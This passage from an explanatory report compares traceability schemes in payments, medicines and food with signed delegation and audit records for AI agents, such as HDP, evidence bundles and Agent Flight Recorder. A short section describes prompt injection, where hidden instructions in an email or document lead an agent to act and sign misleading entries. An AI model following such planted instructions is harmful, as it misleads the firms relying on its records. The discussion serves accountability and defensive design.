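When the manufacturer pays a foreign supplier, the payment may go through several banks. The banks send one another instructions over Swift, a network for financial messages. Each payment instruction contains a Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR), which Swift's *What is a UETR?* compares to the tracking number on a parcel. The sender creates the UETR, which has 36 characters, or 32 without the hyphens. A W3C trace identifier also has 32 characters, so the important differences between the two are in the rules for using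 them.

W3C's standard lets a service restart a trace, but Swift requires a bank in the middle of the chain to pass the UETR on unchanged, according to its *MT Standards Release 2018 is bigger and has more impact than most*. Sometimes a bank sends the customer's instruction directly to the supplier's bank and moves the money separately through other banks. The message that moves the money must then have the same UETR as the customer's instruction, which keeps the two routes connected.

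The requirement took effect on 18 November 2018 for all Swift users, including banks that had not joined gpi, Swift's service for tracked payments. Any party in the chain can use the reference to locate the payment, and the sender automatically receives status updates. At first only gpi banks could look payments up in Swift's Tracker, but Swift made a standard version available to its other customers from 2019, so they too can locate a payment without searching another bank's records.

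Swift credits the references with fast, efficient processing, but this is its own description, not a measurement. The effect would be hard to measure separately because the reference came into use together with the Tracker and the rest of gpi. The 2018 rule is better evidence that a network can get all its members to include a reference than that the reference makes payments faster.

The rule covers only instructions sent over Swift. If a bank passes the payment on through a domestic system that has no field for the UETR, the trail ends there. If another bank later sends the payment over Swift again and has received no UETR, it must create a new one. The new reference is valid but contains nothing about the old one, so the payment has two separate histories. Software traces break in the same way when a program receives no traceparent header.

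A UETR identifies a payment but not what it was for, so a transfer that settles several orders is as hard to match to order 7731 as a monthly invoice is.

### Medicines: an identifier on each package

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires firms to trace medicines to the individual package. Each package has a barcode containing a product number, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, according to Freyr Solutions, a company that advises on regulation. The serial number distinguishes a package from others in the same lot.

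Firms mainly record sales, for example from a manufacturer to a wholesaler or from a wholesaler to a pharmacy. According to Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, the law will require small pharmacies to exchange data about each transaction electronically, check suspect products, answer other firms' requests to verify a product, and provide tracing for each package.

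Firms can verify an identifier while disclosing very little. A pharmacy that suspects a counterfeit can send the package's identifier to the manufacturer and ask whether it is genuine, and the manufacturer can answer without sharing its sales records. But the check covers only the identifier, so a fake package with a copied serial number might pass.

The electronic requirements were due to take effect in November 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, postponed enforcement and then granted exemptions of different lengths:

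| Firms | End of exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies and other dispensers with 26 or more full-time employees | 27 November 2025 |
| Smaller dispensers | 27 November 2027 |

On 6 August 2026, FDA extended small dispensers' exemption by a year from 27 November 2026, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now defines a small dispenser as one whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. FDA plans to use the extra year to finish assessing how these pharmacies are coping and to hold a public meeting. Where applicable, the exemption also covers the firms that trade with them, so a wholesaler may continue to use older methods when it supplies a small pharmacy. More than a decade after Congress passed the law, electronic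 tracing of a package can therefore still stop one step before the patient.

### Food: a code for each lot

US law already required many food firms to record their immediate suppliers and customers, but exempted farms and restaurants. An example in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) shows how slow this can make an investigation. People fall ill after eating at two restaurants or buying from a grocery store, and 15 firms supplied the three businesses, directly or indirectly. Investigators have to trace the records back from firm to firm until they find a packer common to all three supply chains.

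FDA's newer *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* adds a traceability lot code for foods that often cause outbreaks, such as leafy greens, soft cheeses and shell eggs. Firms must keep records of seven events: harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing vessel, shipping, receiving and transformation, which includes processing, mixing and repacking. A firm normally assigns a new code only when it first packs the food, receives it from a fishing vessel or transforms it. A firm that only ships the food must keep the existing code.

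For shredded lettuce, with invented codes, the records might look like this:

| Event | Firm | Lot code |
|---|---|---|
| Initial packing | Packer | Assigns 52 |
| Shipping and receiving | Packer and processor | 52 |
| Transformation: shredding lots 52 and 61 together | Processor | Assigns S9 and links it to 52 and 61 |
| Shipping and receiving | Processor, distributor and restaurant | S9 |

Lot S9 has two parents, which a tree of spans could not represent without span links. A lot code only has to be unique within the records of the firm that assigned it, so another packer might also have a lot 52. Firms must therefore pass on information about where the code came from. With the code and this information, investigators can go from the restaurant to the processor without questioning the distributor first.

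A firm must give FDA its records within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time that FDA has agreed to. During an outbreak, these can include a sortable spreadsheet. The firm does not have to open its records to competitors. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a non-profit that Congress set up to support FDA, the rule also allows the firm to send its customer a reference that FDA can use to find out where the lot code originated, instead of telling the customer directly.

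Firms can organise records of such events using Electronic Product Code Information Services (EPCIS), a standard from GS1, the organisation behind common product barcodes. An EPCIS record describes what happened to which objects, when and where, and names the business step, such as shipping. FDA may use EPCIS in the system it is building to receive food records, but doesn't require firms to use the standard. FDA now expects to finish the system by July 2028.

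### Seventeen years to enforce a rule

Congress ordered the food rule in January 2011 and gave FDA two years to propose it. FDA published its proposal in 2020, after two advocacy groups had sued the agency over missed deadlines, and the final rule in November 2022. Firms had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In August 2025 FDA proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028, and in November Congress barred it from using that year's funds to enforce the rule before then. FDA describes its extension only as a proposal but says it will follow Congress's instruction.

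The lot code is also in dispute. Congress told FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in how firms track lots. Marler (2026), in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, argues that this would remove the only part of the rule that makes investigations faster. He expects the outcome to depend on the funding bill that must replace a temporary one by 11 December 2026. Marler, a lawyer for many victims of a 2026 outbreak of the parasite Cyclospora that made more than 20,000 people ill, thinks missing lot codes probably caused much of the delay in tracing the lettuce. A House committee told FDA to run four trials of whether investigators could manage without lot codes from restaurants, shops and the warehouses that supply them. FDA maintains that it needs the records, but Beach (2026), in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*, reported that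 in October 2026 it was planning to exempt restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million.

Some objections are practical. Warehouses receive pallets that contain several lots and mix them further as they fill shelves. FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule’s Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* reports that some warehouses would have to scan every case to know which lots they had shipped. Many infer the lots from when each one arrived and the order in which staff pick them. FDA asks whether a warehouse could report its best inference and the other possibilities. For example, it might report that a shipment contained ten boxes each from lots 5, 6 and 7, and note that lots 4 and 8 might also be in it.

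This is a sensible compromise for an outbreak, because investigators can compare several restaurants. If one may have received lots 4 to 8 and another lots 7 to 11, the shared source is probably lot 7 or 8. Someone investigating the order for the wrong part has no other order to compare it with, so a list of five possible chatbot conversations would be much less useful.

### Could AI-involved work have a lot code?

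A shared reference is workable in payments, medicines and food because firms pass on a countable object, record a small set of agreed events and have to disclose only a little, and because some organisation can make them take part. AI-involved work only partly meets these conditions.

Counting goods helps people notice missing records. If a distributor received 100 cases of lettuce and can account for only 90, someone may look for the other ten. But if a salesperson copies a chatbot's answer to ten customers without recording the copies, counting won't reveal the missing records, because the salesperson still has the original.

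A suggestion can also change each time someone passes it on. Suppose the chatbot had mentioned a condition in its answer:

| Step | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers the salesperson | "P-4471-S may fit if the thread is the same" | – |
| Salesperson writes to the manufacturer | "P-4471-S is a direct replacement" | The condition has gone |
| Engineer speaks to the manager | "That should be fine" | The engineer has added their own judgement |
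| Manager approves the order | "Approve" | The suggestion has become a decision |

The food rule is a better model for this case than Swift's requirement to pass on the reference unchanged, which would be enough if everyone forwarded the chatbot's exact words. Under the food rule, each person would create a new reference and link it to the earlier one. But a processor knows which lots went into the shredder, whereas the engineer may not know how far the email, a drawing or years of experience shaped their opinion.

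The parts are easier to trace. The supplier could put a lot number on the box and link it to order 7731. The manufacturer could then find every part from the same delivery, but not the reason for buying them.

Firms could probably agree on a short, fixed list of events for AI-involved work, such as generating, forwarding, editing, summarising and approving. Software could tell some of these apart automatically, for example by comparing an email with the chatbot's answer to see whether anyone had edited the text.

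An investigator would learn less from these events than from the food events. If contaminated lettuce went through a shredder, everything that came out is suspect. But a record that someone summarised the chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the summary kept the condition about the thread. The investigator would have to compare the two texts.

Swift can make firms pass on a reference by making it a condition of using its network, and FDA can do so by enforcing a law. No comparable body covers the manufacturer, the supplier and the chatbot company. The projects that maintain MCP and A2A leave trace context optional.

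Voluntary adoption would bring little benefit at first, because a chain is complete only if every firm in it takes part. If half of all firms took part, independently of one another, about 3 percent of five-firm chains would be complete. FDA gives a similar reason for setting one compliance date for the whole food industry: even firms that were nearly ready depended on accurate data from partners that were not.

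A large manufacturer could make the reference a condition of its purchasing contracts, and an online marketplace could require it for every order. This would work best when one ordering system sends the order directly to another. A salesperson who opens a chatbot in another browser window could easily leave the reference out without anyone noticing. Small firms might also get exemptions, as small pharmacies and restaurants have, although their staff may be just as likely to ask a chatbot.

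The food rule's indirect reference would also work well for limiting who can read a chatbot conversation. The chatbot company could send a reference with its answer, and the salesperson could copy that reference into the email. The manufacturer couldn't open the conversation, but an independent expert could if the firms' contracts allowed it.

The expert would still need more information than a food investigator does. The FDA can trace lettuce from places, dates, quantities and lot codes, but the expert would have to read the conversation to find out why the substitute seemed suitable. If the companies disclosed only the time of the chatbot's answer, the manufacturer would know where the suggestion came from but not whether the chatbot had warned about the thread.

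## Signed records of delegation between agents and firms

A shared reference works only while the firms trust each other's records, and that trust may disappear if the manufacturer asks for compensation. Anyone who sees a trace identifier can copy it. After the part failed, the supplier could write a backdated record in which the manufacturer's agent had asked for P-4471-S, and add the trace identifier of order 7731. It could also leave the identifier out of an embarrassing record or replace it with an invented one. The identifier doesn't show who wrote a record or when, so Reid and colleagues propose signed records. Several recent designs show what such records could contain.

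### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a record, software calculates a short code, the signature, from the record and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact record, but only the holder of the private key can create a new one. With Ed25519, a common method, a public key is 32 bytes and a signature is 64 bytes.

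This avoids a weakness of KYA's log, where anyone who can check the entries can also forge them. But the firms still have to agree on which key belongs to whom. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, advise firms to keep dated records of who held each key, including replaced or cancelled keys. Otherwise the supplier could later deny that a key belonged to its agent.

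A signature protects a single record. Each record can also include a hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain that protects the sequence, as in KYA.

### A record with three hops

Suppose the supplier has replaced its salesperson with an AI sales agent, and the manager authorises the purchase before the manufacturer's agent contacts the supplier. Each time someone passes authority on, they sign a statement. The example below simplifies the authority chain that Alshammari and Bahsi use, in which each statement also has an expiry time and a hash of the message it accompanies.

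| Hop | Signer | Statement | Authority passes to | Hash of previous hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Buy up to 200 of P-4471 at no more than €2 each | Manufacturer's agent | none |
| 2 | Manufacturer's agent | Supply 200 of P-4471 at €1.80 each for order 7731 | Supplier's agent | 5c1e…82a0 |
| 3 | Supplier's agent | Pack 200 of P-4471 for order 7731 | Supplier's warehouse system | e94b…07d3 |

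A verifier checks the three signatures, the two hashes, and whether each signer had received the authority it passed on. These checks catch most changes:

| What happens | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Someone changes 200 to 2,000 in hop 2 | The agent's signature no longer fits, and neither does the hash in hop 3 |
| Someone removes hop 2 | The hash in hop 3 matches nothing, and the manager never gave authority to the supplier's agent |
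| The supplier invents its own hop 2 | It cannot sign as the manufacturer's agent |
| The supplier's agent writes P-4471-S in hop 3 | The signatures and hashes fit, but hop 2 did not allow that part |
| Someone removes hop 3 | Nothing, because hops 1 and 2 are a valid shorter chain |

The fourth change matters most in the case of the wrong part. If the warehouse system had checked the delegation chain before packing, it would have held the substitute until someone with authority approved it.

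The last change succeeds because no later record depends on hop 3. One remedy is for the recipient to sign a receipt and send it back, so that both sides have evidence of the handoff. In the design by Alshammari and Bahsi, the receipt records that the recipient accepted a particular message for processing under a particular version of its policy. It doesn't show that anyone read the message or acted on it. Their software gave the expected answer in all 2,000 receipt tests, most of which used missing or altered receipts.

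The chain also creates a commercial problem. If the manufacturer's agent sends hop 1 to the supplier, the supplier learns that the manager would have paid €2. The agent could send only the hash of hop 1 and keep the statement itself in case of a dispute, but then the supplier couldn't check the agent's authority before shipping.

### Naming who acts for whom

Two older standards can describe such a chain, but neither has each participant sign its own step. OAuth is a common standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. The program presents an access token, a digital pass that limits what it may do. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, a program can exchange one token for another when it passes work on. The new token can list everyone who has acted for the person so far. After the second hop, it might contain:

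```json
{
  "sub": "manager@manufacturer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sales-agent@supplier",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@manufacturer" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, here the supplier's agent, and the `act` nested inside it names an earlier actor. When a program decides whether to allow a request, it must ignore the earlier actors, which the standard calls "informational only".

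An authorisation server, which issues tokens, writes this history, so anyone relying on it has to trust that server. The standard also doesn't require the server to check that the manager's token and the agent's token come from the same task. A compromised program could therefore present two valid tokens from different tasks and receive a new one that records a delegation that never happened.

W3C's *PROV DM* defines a general vocabulary for recording where things came from and who was involved. Its relation `actedOnBehalfOf` names a delegate, the party the delegate acted for and, optionally, the activity. In simplified form, the manufacturer might write:

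```
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing-agent, manager, order-7731)
actedOnBehalfOf(manager, manufacturer, order-7731)
```

In PROV, its vocabulary for recording provenance, W3C gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears. This helps firms, which may be able to agree on who acted for whom long before they agree on who should pay. PROV is only a vocabulary, though, so the firms would have to add the signatures themselves.

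### Carrying the manager's instruction to every agent

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that sends a person's original authorisation along with the work. When a manager starts a task, software creates and signs a token containing the manager's identity, a plain-language description of what they authorised, limits such as the permitted tools, and an expiry time, normally 24 hours later. Each agent then adds a numbered entry with its name, the time and a summary of its action. The signature on each entry covers everything before it.

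A recipient checks seven things: the protocol version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering, the signature on each entry, the number of entries and the working session for which the software issued the token. The recipient needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the time. It doesn't have to contact a server, whereas OAuth needs one for every exchange. Dalugoda gives a checking time of under two milliseconds and a size of 4 to 8 kilobytes for a token with ten entries, but describes no experiment behind these figures.

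The first version has a serious weakness when used between firms, because the issuer's key signs every entry. If the manufacturer issues the token, the supplier's agent can't sign its own entry, so the manufacturer has to sign for it or share its private key. Either way, the entry would be poor evidence against the supplier, who could say the manufacturer wrote it. Dalugoda acknowledges that these signatures don't prove which agent produced an entry, and plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

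Every recipient can also read the manager's instruction, because HDP signs its tokens but doesn't encrypt them. An agent may remove the manager's identity before forwarding a token, but this invalidates the original signature, so the recipient can no longer verify the token.

### Keeping evidence for a later dispute

A dispute may begin after the supplier has replaced its software or stopped answering questions. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore propose saving an evidence bundle for each message between agents. Each bundle contains the message, the sender's signature and proof that the message is in an append-only log, to which entries should only be added. It can also contain the chain of authority, a receipt and a signature from a witness who saw the state of the log. A reviewer can check the whole bundle without contacting either firm.

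Before the work starts, the firms agree on a policy that lists the checks a bundle must pass. This prevents either firm from later claiming more than the checks showed. For example, if the policy doesn't require a receipt, an accepted bundle doesn't show that the supplier received the order.

The tests used 1,200 messages from 300 invented healthcare cases, in which a doctor refers a patient, a consultant orders a scan, a laboratory returns the result and someone submits an insurance claim. The software rejected all 17 bundles that the researchers had deliberately damaged or misused.

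In a harder test, the researchers took an insurance claim that relied on one scan result and replaced that result with another genuine one for the same case and examination. An early version of the software accepted the substitute in all 50 tests because every signature was correct. The researchers then made each claim include a signed reference to the exact result it relied on, and the corrected version rejected all 200 substitutions in a new set of tests. The fault resembles using the manager's approval of one part for another part, and the fix resembles binding an approval to a single order.

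A typical bundle was 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes. Checking one took about 0.65 seconds for most messages and 0.93 seconds for an insurance claim, including the time to start the program. The software spent much of this time reading every entry in the log of checkpoints, which are signed summaries of the message log. In a separate test, each entry took about a quarter of a millisecond, so a log with a million entries would take around four minutes to read once. Alshammari and Bahsi plan to speed this up.

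In the prototype, the same operator controlled the log and the witness. A real witness would have to be independent, because the design offers no protection if everyone who produces the evidence colludes.

### Catching a firm that keeps two histories

The manufacturer could keep two logs, one in which the manager approved P-4471-S and one in which nobody did, and produce whichever suited it. Both logs could have valid hash chains and signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), makes this detectable by publishing a small fingerprint of the log at regular intervals.

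For each action, the recorder saves what the agent proposed, which rules it had to pass, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also saves the sources the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task. It adds each entry to a hash chain and makes a fingerprint of every 100 entries as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
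2. It combines the root with the fingerprint of the previous batch and hashes them: *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where *M*ₜ is the root and *R*ₜ the new fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public database copied across many computers, whose past entries are very hard to change.

The manufacturer can prove that an entry was in a batch of 100 by disclosing only that entry and about seven hashes. The blockchain doesn't store the entries' contents.

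Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected 90 percent of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Adding the Merkle tree detected them all. Only the published fingerprints detected a second version of the log, and they did so in all ten tests.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on it. Larger batches cost less but leave more recent entries unprotected. At one event a second, with batches of 100, someone could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of work.

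The manufacturer and the supplier probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an independent timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the firms choose one in advance, and the manufacturer and supplier could name one in their purchasing contract. The researchers did not test their system against such a service. With either method, a published fingerprint can't restore an entry that the manufacturer has deleted.

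| Design | What it records | Who can check it | Measured cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The person, the current actor and earlier actors | Anyone who trusts the issuing server | None given | None given |
| PROV | Who acted for whom, and what influenced what | Nobody, unless the firms add signatures | None given | None given |
| HDP | The person's instruction and each agent's summary | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | None; the estimate is under 2 ms to check ten entries | Published software, but no reported test |
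| Evidence bundles | One message, its place in a log, the authority for it and possibly a receipt | Anyone with the trusted keys, the checkpoint log and the agreed policy | 0.65 to 0.93 seconds to check; 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes | 1,200 invented messages, plus altered evidence |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Each action, from proposal to effect | Anyone who has the entry and its proof | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event | Invented logs, and 38 events from a real coding agent |

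The times in the last two rows measure different work. An agent's software has to record every event, but a reviewer might check a bundle only once, after something has gone wrong, when a one-second wait hardly matters.

### Valid records of false statements

Suppose the supplier's agent signs the statement "P-4471-S is a direct replacement", but the part has the wrong thread. The signature shows that the agent's key signed those words, but doesn't show that they are true. It can still be useful, because the manufacturer may need a false statement that the supplier can't deny making in order to win compensation.

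An agent can also sign something false because someone has deceived it. In an attack called prompt injection, a document or email contains hidden instructions that the agent follows. Dalugoda argues that HDP helps because an action nobody delegated would be detectable by its lack of a valid token. But if the attack makes a genuine agent add a validly signed entry with a misleading summary, the entry passes every check. Dalugoda leaves that problem to the software that uses the protocol.

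The argument from a missing token also depends on almost everyone using HDP. If all the supplier's customers used it, an order without a token would be suspicious. As long as few do, a missing token usually means only that the customer doesn't use the protocol. Alshammari and Bahsi are more careful and don't treat a missing bundle as proof of anything.

A firm that takes part can still leave entries out of the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder protects the entries it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all. To make it harder to hide a tool call, they suggest running the program that passes on the agent's tool calls in a protected part of a processor, which could prove to outsiders that nobody had altered the program.

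### Authority and influence

A complete and truthful chain of authority could still omit the source of the wrong part. In the original story, the manager authorised the manufacturer's agent, and the agent placed an order with the supplier. The salesperson asked the chatbot for advice but gave it no authority to act, so the chatbot would not appear in the chain.

For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping two graphs. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it went. In the wrong-part story, authority passed from the manager to the supplier, while the suggestion passed from the chatbot to the manager.

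Some designs can record part of the second graph. PROV has a relation for quoted text, so the salesperson could record that the offer quoted the chatbot's answer. Agent Flight Recorder saves hashes of the documents an agent retrieved, which would show that the agent had the supplier's email, but not which sentence affected the order. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that such reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

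If a person pastes a paragraph into an email or gives advice on a call, someone still has to record the influence before anyone can sign the record.

### Few agents sign their requests

Dalugoda's claim that only one of 30 AI agents signs its requests comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025, and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Six others identified themselves to websites in much the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some developers may sign requests without saying so publicly, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

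A signed web request contains much less than a delegation record. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison captured one from ChatGPT. The signature covered the website's address, the type of request, the page and the name of the signing service, and it expired after an hour. It did not name the user or cover the body of the request, where an order would normally list the part and quantity. A supplier could use such a signature to show that ChatGPT sent a request, but not who authorised it.

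According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser in its newer product also signs requests so that website owners can recognise genuine traffic and let it through. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* how a website can find the public key it needs to check a signed request. An IETF working group has taken up their draft, so a common standard may follow.

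Standards for delegation are less advanced. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six ways to preserve the history that OAuth treats as informational. Some disclose only part of the chain, which might help the manufacturer keep its dealings with other firms private. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent way to describe agents that act for people across organisations. Both are individual proposals that no working group has adopted. HDP had the same status in March 2026.

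Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated and let the person challenge them afterwards. Request signing has probably spread sooner than delegation records because it immediately helps the agent get into a website. A delegation record adds overhead to every order and may be useful only for the few that end in a dispute.
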